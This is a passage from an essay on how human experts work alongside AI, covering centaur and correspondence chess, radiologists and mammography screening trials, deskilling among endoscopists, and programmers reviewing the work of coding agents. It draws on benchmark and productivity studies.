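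They also claimed to see further ahead than the engines. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, so it can miss a win beyond that limit. The Danish player who won the fifth tournament in 2007 gave an example. His game looked like a draw, but he knew that engines were poor at judging distant endings with only kings and pawns. He looked for one and found a winning sequence that no engine he tested could evaluate correctly in reasonable time.

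Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. A single tournament is weak evidence for this, but other research gives it some support. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) cites research that compared players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them. The skill that mattered was knowing the engines, and it could lose its value when a new version removed the weaknesses a player had learned to correct.

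### Were the teams better than engines?

In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the teams' advantage. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge play in all eight freestyle tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008. He compared the resulting 850 data points, each covering at least 100 moves, with 849 from engines playing alone in the same years. Half of the engine-only points came from computer championships and half from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

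His first measure was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. The second was the average error, meaning the value a player lost per move by Stockfish's evaluation. The third scaled each error according to how one-sided the position was. Players make larger errors when one side is well ahead, and Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that this effect is much stronger for people than for computers. Without scaling, a team that relaxed in a won game would look worse than it was.

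Freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by matching moves. They took slightly less than half when ranked by the two error measures.

These results are compatible because the first measure counts how often a player departs from Stockfish's choice, not how much each departure weakens the position. In a hypothetical example, a team matches Stockfish on seven moves out of ten and loses 0.10 of a pawn on each of the other three, so its average error is 0.03 of a pawn per move. An engine matches on only five moves but loses 0.04 on each of the others, so its average error is 0.02.

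Regan attributed the teams' weaker results on error to the CEGT matches, where engines made smaller errors than in other computer events. CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 or 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The extra time may explain much of the difference. Some freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, which probably makes the teams look more like engines than they were. Regan's figures therefore support the claim that people improved the choice of moves in those years, but they don't show that a team could beat an engine given twice as long to think.

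### The person runs out of time

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had emphasized freestyle chess in a book on the future of work, suspected that the human contribution was ending. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) he listed what a person could still do: steer the engine's search, investigate positions where engines disagreed, manage the clock and set traps in the opening. These all took time, and in games lasting a minute or less people had added nothing for years. At ninety minutes a game, the best teams had still been ahead of engines alone around 2008, but some users of an engine forum thought this was no longer true. They believed people still helped when each move could take a day. Cowen expected that someone who helped a computer read medical scans could likewise contribute for years, with more effort each year, and then suddenly have nothing to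 add.

The next year the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka, an engine from 2008. In Naroditsky, in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he reports three losses and a draw. Ratings give a rough idea of how Rybka would have done without him. For a player rated d points below the opponent,

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

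Rybka's rating was about 240 points below Stockfish's, so its expected score was 0.20 points a game, or 0.8 over four games. Paired with a grandmaster, it scored 0.5. Four games are too few to show that he weakened it, but the result doesn't suggest that he helped. In the first game he made the losing mistake that Rybka recommended, and in the third he rejected its correct advice. The best evidence that he contributed is the draw, in which he chose an opening that Rybka rated poorly and locked the pawns together. Stockfish then moved its pieces back and forth for about fifty moves without breaking through.

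Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could still outplay the best computers. That year an engine won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-computer team came third.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study why people lose their usefulness. Each team paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When they chose different moves, a "manager" picked one of the two. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and each version of the team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

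| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained on which member does better where | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The trained program did better than the chess expert, which fits the amateurs' emphasis on knowing one's engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger. Both realistic managers, the program and the expert, still helped when the gap between Leela and its weaker partner was small, but neither beat Leela alone once the gap grew. Only the oracle could still find the few moves on which the weaker partner was worth following.

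They take the oracle's success as evidence that a much weaker human partner could in principle still contribute a lot. This evidence is weak, because the oracle knew how its opponent would reply and might have gained from almost any second source of moves. No real player has that knowledge, and a team gains little from an adviser who is occasionally right if it can't tell when the adviser is right.

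### Correspondence chess

Human help should remain useful to engines longest where players have the most time to think. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the rules allow engines. One International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) event that began in June 2024 gave each player 50 days at the start and five more for each of the first 50 moves.

Jon Edwards, an American, won the federation's 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a published guide and the engines of the day favoured castling, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could block that ending and draw, so he moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won.

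Engines based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps. In the world final, Edwards manoeuvred for dozens of moves against a Russian opponent, but his plan required more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, and chess rules allow a draw after 50. He won the title on a tie-break with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In the 1960s, Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

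In Edwards's final, 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or about 97%.

The next final was even closer. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a computer-chess forum discussion, Jouni (2023) noted that the first 55 games had all been drawn, which was no surprise "when 17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". By late December 2023 there had been nine wins, all after the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion. Ten players shared the title. Even a final in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position and so makes opening research less useful, needed an extra tie-break. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, this tie-break favoured the player with the lower rating.

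*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025 draws made up around 98% of games in many tournaments. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, was organising a trial of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, in which thirteen players would play 78 games. A win would score 5–0, and a draw 3–1 if one side finished with more material and 2–2 otherwise. The system was meant to break ties by rewarding an advantage too small to win.

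One reader objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and predicted that players would stop making sacrifices. Another thought correspondence chess was no longer needed, since engines already had their own championship. Even if the system separates the players, it won't show that people contribute anything, because a player could get a 3–1 draw by using a faster computer.

### What the draws can prove

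*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that Cowen and Kasparov encouraged complacency by presenting the centaur, a human working with a machine, as the future of work. Branwen said that "the centaur era lasted barely a decade" in chess and a year at most in the board game Go, and that a human partner was a liability after that.

His estimate of a decade is about right for games that last an hour or two. But in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue, Edwards had days for each move and was still finding winning ideas that engines had missed.

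The claim that people became a liability is harder to establish. Near-universal draws show that nobody can gain an edge over opponents with similar engines, but not that a person makes an engine worse. Suppose an engine alone would lose two games in a hundred and draw the rest, and a careful player turns one of those losses into a draw. The player adds half a point per hundred games, or 0.08 of a point in a sixteen-game final, which is too little to notice. If chess is a draw with best play, as these results suggest, there is also very little left to gain. A proper test would match teams against the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and time. Correspondence finals include no engines playing alone, and the 2017 freestyle result is only one event.

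Some evidence suggests that human operators do harm, but more through clerical work than through judgement. Few games now have a winner, and some of those are decided by a player mistyping a move, running out of time or dying. A program that entered its own moves would avoid these problems. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* reports that, outside chess too, people do better with an algorithm's help but often not as well as the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of human and AI teams found the same pattern on average.

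On avturchin's post, a reader objected that chess is a poor guide to other work because both players see everything and have a limited set of legal moves. The objection is serious because a translator can phone a client to ask what an ambiguous clause means, but a chess player can't find out anything about the position that the engine doesn't have. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when they liked the result. That is fair, and it is a good reason to withdraw the optimistic lesson, but it doesn't make the pessimistic lesson any safer to generalise. Chess does show that a team's lead over a machine in one year is poor evidence that it will still lead ten years later.

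### Paid to play without an engine

People still follow chess, although some expected the public to lose interest after Deep Blue. In November 2026 Sindarov and Gukesh were playing for the world championship, and Chess Mail followed the first game live with commentary from grandmasters. The professional circuit also continues, with events such as Norway Chess, which The Week in Chess covered in June.

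Engines have tournaments too. The New Atlantis describes one, streamed online, in which two dozen programs played for a month and the last two met in 200 games. The engines play better than any human, but *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* argues that people watch chess to see humans struggle against each other and sometimes fail, and that hardly anyone watches for perfect moves. A power loom could replace a hand weaver because buyers of cloth don't care who wove it, whereas the human players are part of what chess spectators want to see.

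People often compare the survival of human chess with that of running races, which survived the car. Kasparov rejects the comparison because engines have improved human chess, while cars don't make runners faster. A child far from any good coach can now practise against a top-level opponent at home. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and nobody did so at a younger age until 1991. By 2010, twenty players had. The engine therefore complements the professional in training, though it would substitute for the professional during a game.

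Professional chess players can still earn money from their games because the rules forbid them to use engines. Online chess sites run software to detect players who secretly consult one. Correspondence chess allows engines, and players in one event that began in June 2024 competed for almost two years for a first prize of €900.

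## Doctors who read medical images

Cowen expected people who help computers read medical scans to stay useful for years and then suddenly have nothing to add. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that this point was already near for radiologists, the physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "We should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that software would interpret images better than they could within five years, or ten at most.

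Ten years later the United States is short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their number has grown by about 10% since the speech and that their average salary rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. According to Knowable Magazine, the profession will probably grow by at least another 26% over the next three decades.

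In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been talking only about analysing images, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. His narrower claim has held up much better than his career advice. A radiology residency takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and began one in 2016 qualified at about the time he expected software to outperform radiologists at reading images. That doctor has done very well so far, but may work for another 25 years.

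### Why radiologists are still in demand

The simplest explanation is that doctors are ordering more scans. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had health insurance. AI may have contributed by making imaging cheaper and faster, but the growth began long before hospitals had much AI. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the billed workload of more than 35,000 academic radiologists rose by 60% from 2008 to 2020. The number of doctors entering the specialty has not kept pace.

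As with cotton cloth, though, higher sales create jobs only while each unit still needs some labour. Suppose that a radiologist spends 60% of her time reading scans and 40% on other work, such as advising surgeons and performing procedures. If AI halves her reading time per scan, her department can do the same work in 70% of the hours. Both scans and other work would then have to increase by about 43% to keep everyone busy, so a 25% rise would not be enough.

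This suggests that AI has not yet come close to halving reading time. Software from a company founded by Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. Growing demand can easily absorb a saving of that size.

Work other than reading scans protects some radiologists more than others. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when AI speeds up reading, doctors spend more time consulting colleagues, monitoring patients and doing procedures. That is plausible for a hospital radiologist who treats patients. But Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, and a job like that consists almost entirely of reading scans.

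Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, also keep physicians in the process by paying for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a tumour, so a hospital has a reason to want a doctor's name on the report even when no insurer requires it. But neither the payment rule nor the fear of a lawsuit determines how many radiologists a hospital needs. A radiologist who signs 400 AI-drafted reports in a day satisfies the payment rule as well as one who reads 100 scans herself.

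The software also has limits. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by early 2026, but most of these radiology tools support a physician and do not work alone. They can also behave differently in a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught 54% of cancers, including those that came to light up to 39 months later, while the first radiologist to read each scan had caught 44%. The researchers also ran the system at twelve working sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a mammogram.

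Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Hospitals are hiring because the number of scans is growing, but they need radiologists to read those scans only because of the software's limits and the rules. If the software improved and the rules stayed the same, radiologists would still have to sign the reports, but hospitals might need far fewer radiologists.

### An AI more accurate than most of its users

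Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on a chest CT scan, while radiologists find 90%. He would keep the radiologist, because she will find some of the nodules that the AI misses. How many she finds depends on whether she and the AI tend to miss the same ones. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she would find about 45 of those. If the AI misses mainly faint nodules that she would overlook too, she might find only 5. She can also cancel out this benefit entirely by wrongly dismissing some of the 950 nodules that the AI found.

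Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with the AI's estimates, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. Some participants read the same patients' X-rays several times, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one doctor's judgement of the same X-ray with and without help. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the diagnoses of five experienced chest specialists.

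The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's and took 4% longer, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical model that optimally combined each radiologist's unaided judgement with the AI's estimate would have outperformed 86% of them. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's estimates.

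Agarwal and colleagues found two errors, which they describe with a formula for how a radiologist revises the odds that a patient has a condition. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. In a simplified form,

revised odds = E^b × O^d

O is the radiologist's own odds. E is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its estimate would be for a patient with the condition than for one without it. For someone who weighs both correctly, b and d equal 1. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. With this error alone, they would have wasted much of the AI's help but still improved a little.

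The radiologists also misjudged E. The AI's estimate partly repeats what a radiologist has already seen, because both look at the same X-ray, but they treated it as an independent opinion. In an invented example, one patient in ten has the condition. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Because 40% is far above the usual 10%, it looks like evidence for the condition, with an E of 6. Even at the low weight of 0.26, this raises her estimate from 50% to 61%. But she has already taken the shadow into account. Among patients with a similar shadow, the AI may usually give a higher estimate to those who have the condition, so that an estimate of 40% is half as likely for them as for those who don't. The correct E is then 0.5, and her estimate should have fallen to 33%.

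The results fit this account. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when they rated a condition as very unlikely, and less accurate when they fell in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate.

Autor and Manyika, writing about an earlier version of the study, blame the tool for giving no reasons. When it disagreed with a doctor, she could only choose between its number and her own, whereas two doctors who disagree can ask each other what they saw. They may be right, but the experiment did not include an AI that explained its predictions. CheXpert also dates from 2019 and was not given the clinical history, which was part of what the radiologists could add. A newer system that also used the history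 might leave them with less to add.

Practice may change how radiologists treat an AI's advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patients' death rate did not change. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month, although the total rose by only 16% and reading was no faster. If those figures describe the same scans, far fewer radiologists must have been reading them by the end.

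The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. Death rates are too crude to show which. Even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI gives them a wrong answer, according to a study that Knowable Magazine cites. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the software. She would speak to anyone who accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

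### Breast screening with fewer readers

Breast screening is a natural place to try reading images without a radiologist, because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers in Sweden and Spain tested different ways of using AI to reduce this work.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the Spanish trial, in Córdoba, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classified those from 1 to 7 as normal without any radiologist seeing them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision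 Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers applied both this method and ordinary double reading to each of 31,301 women, so differences between groups of patients could not distort the comparison.

| | MASAI, standard | MASAI, with AI | Córdoba, standard | Córdoba, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
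| Change in radiologists' readings | | −44% | | −63.6% |
| Scans that no radiologist read | none | none | none | 19,917 |

MASAI's final results, published in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening. These cancers matter because screening may have missed them and they are often aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did establish that the AI method was not appreciably worse.

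Screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than screening without it, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared in that time. Some were presumably dangerous tumours that doctors could now treat early, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so we can't tell from it how many cancers were of each kind.

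Jessie Gommers, first author on the trial's final results, said they do not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The results are not evidence against replacement either, since the trial had no group of women whose mammograms were read without a radiologist.

Some of that evidence comes from Córdoba. The two methods together found 252 cancers, of which the AI method missed 24 and standard reading missed 54. Eleven of the AI method's misses were in scans that the software had cleared alone, about one in every 1,800 it cleared. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, a newer kind of mammogram that builds a three-dimensional picture. The AI method's other 13 misses were in scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

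Radiologists were not technically redundant even for the scans that looked safest, because they found 11 cancers there that the software did not. But this took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. At a hypothetical $10 per reading, each of these cancers would have cost about $36,000 to find. A health service might gladly pay that, unless it is short of radiologists and needs them for patients who are more likely to be ill.

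The higher detection rate came from the 11,384 scans that radiologists still read, because the software finds no cancer by clearing a scan. Radiologists found about 3 cancers per 1,000 readings under the standard method and 10 per 1,000 with the AI. Automating part of the work made the rest more valuable, as it did for the lens maker whose machine had taken over grinding.

The method also produced more false alarms. The share of women whom doctors called back for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of nearly 15%. The researchers had set a limit of a 5% relative increase for calling the method no worse than standard reading. They also could not count the cancers that both methods missed and that appeared later, because every woman had been through both.

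*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans. Sending radiologists only the scans the AI rated high-risk could have cut their reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Nobody acted on the AI's results, so the study can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only high-risk scans.

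### A licence to work alone

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it had European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls the certification a world first for breast screening. In eye care, American regulators had already authorised a system in 2018 that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the result. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of healthy patients.

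Vara's certificate covers only organised screening, so the software may not read scans alone for a woman who has found a lump. It may close only the cases it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other scan. National guidelines still apply, and some forbid software from reading scans alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, a second system sets the threshold for each site and monitors changes in the mammography equipment and in daily performance. If its measurements move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan.

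Such monitoring should quickly catch a broken scanner or a faulty software update, but it is less likely to catch a small decline in accuracy. If a site screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds 67 cancers, that number will often vary by about eight from year to year by chance. The count would therefore not reveal it if the software began to miss five more cancers a year. Nobody would have read those scans, so the missed cancers would be discovered only when the women developed symptoms or attended their next screening.

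The fallback also depends on the site still having enough radiologists. A programme that used the software to halve its reading staff could not suddenly return to full reading, and the remaining staff would be out of practice with ordinary scans, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

The Next Web mainly criticizes the evidence Vara relies on, a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with its software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists in that study read the scans with the AI's help and chose when to use it, so the study did not test the software working alone. Córdoba did test this, but with another company's product.

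Radiologists' objections to autonomous reading go beyond any one product. Langlotz points out that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person would not, and nobody can correct them if nobody reads the scan. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the doctors who ran the Córdoba trial think their method could be safe, but they asked for more research on its legal and safety implications. They added that screening programmes must consider the ethics of relying on AI for the first read if they want patients to trust them.

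Both objections are reasons for caution, but double reading also misses cancers, and in Córdoba it missed more than twice as many as the AI method. Radiologists could reasonably insist that a programme check a random sample of the scans its software has cleared. But at the rate seen in Córdoba, a sample of 1,800 scans would contain only about one cancer.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies read live video from a camera inside the bowel. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they go. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for those working without it.

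In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of how doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

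A loss of skill is one explanation for the decline. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, so they may have got out of the habit of searching. But the study that found the decline was observational, and its patients changed too. After the AI arrived, fewer of them were women and more had sedation. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for such differences, although Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients went without AI. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before and slightly more cancers, though there were too few cancers for the increase to mean much.

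Two follow-ups are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

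| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced group, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. The trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

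Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to having AI's help, then become careful again after they stop using it.

In Japan, researchers followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, notes that the best of them improved, but that the team included developers of the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that in the same data doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors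 with trivial growths. The Japanese study did not assign patients at random, so doctors may instead have used AI less often for the sickest patients, although the researchers had tried to match the two groups.

If the Polish result is right, some of the trials that favour AI may have made it look better than it is, because the doctors working without it had already become worse from using it earlier. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou finds it hard to establish without examining each trial's design.

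The benefit would also depend on how a hospital used the tool. The 8-point gain in the trials and the 6-point loss in Poland come from different patients, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. By that estimate, a hospital that used AI for half of its colonoscopies would gain 8 points on those and lose 6 on the others, an average gain of just 1 point. A hospital that used AI for every colonoscopy would gain 8 points. But its endoscopists would then get no practice working without AI, which they would have to do if the software failed. If they did practise without it, they would be less likely to find those patients' adenomas.

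## Programmers and coding agents

An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera, but many programmers no longer write most of their own code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. An interactive agent edits the files itself while the programmer directs it. An autonomous agent takes a written request, works on it alone and returns a finished change.

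That leaves the programmer to specify what the software should do and to decide whether the agent's work is good enough. Neither task is new. Programmers who share a codebase have long submitted proposed changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges them into the program. But programmers used to review between long stretches of writing code, and for some of them reviewing is now most of the job.

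### What the agents can do

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, runs a test of whether an agent's changes are fit to merge. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of well-known open-source programs wrote the tasks from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and also wrote the marking criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject any change that failed them, and the rest cover matters such as style and readability.

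One task was to add a function that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the other lines straight to the screen. The code worked, and a user would have noticed nothing wrong, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejection, so the change failed.

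Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version with larger tasks and more blockers, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%. A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted mark for the remaining criteria. The score is therefore an average mark, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge, which must be at least as high because no change can earn more than full marks. For example, a model that passed 60 tasks out of 100, with an average mark of 82% on those, would score about 49%.

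The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including design, architecture and video as well as programming, and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest figures for both tests:

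| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (average mark) | Remote Labor Index (projects at professional standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |

A client who gave all their projects to the best agent would get acceptable work about two times in five, and would still need someone who could tell which work was acceptable. Neither test measures how much a person adds to the agent, because the agents work alone in both. Cognition reports from its own experience that models still struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change, and that people therefore have to step in.

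### How much faster the whole job can go

Suppose a change to a program takes 10 hours, of which 4 go on writing code and 6 on working out what the customer wants, reviewing, testing and releasing. A programmer who works 40 hours a week completes 4 changes. If writing becomes instant, each change still takes 6 hours, and the programmer completes 6.7. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instant, then

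output rises at most 1 / (1 − s) times

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If s is 40%, the limit is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 times. If s is 90%, only one hour of the ten is left, and the limit is 10 times.

Automating the last few tasks therefore raises output far more than automating the first few. Automating the first 40% of the job adds two thirds to output, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. At 100%, the formula puts no limit on output, because no work has to wait for the programmer.

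The formula also gives the number of programmers a firm would need if its customers wanted no more software than before. A team of 100 would shrink to 60 in the first case and to 10 in the second. For all 100 jobs to survive, demand would have to rise by 67% or tenfold, respectively, as demand for cotton cloth once did.

The limit assumes that the other six hours stay at six. If agents write code that is harder to review, and the six hours become seven, the programmer completes 5.7 changes a week instead of 6.7. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides some evidence of this from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software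 output or employment.

### From written code to released software

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains at each stage. They took records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and combined them with data on when those developers used AI tools. They then compared users with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

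According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the same developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz reports a similar pattern for interactive agents alone, which raised lines of code by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and releases by 20%.

If commits measured how fast people write code, the formula would imply that writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release, because speeding up 36% of a job by 2.8 times makes the whole job about 1.3 times as fast. That share is plausible, but the calculation is rough because an agent may commit its work more often than a person does.

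The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how readily a producer replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. At 0.25, halving the relative price of AI raises the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 19%. A value of zero would be the strict bottleneck of the table workshop, and a very high value would mean that programmers and agents were close substitutes. On this estimate, they are still strong complements.

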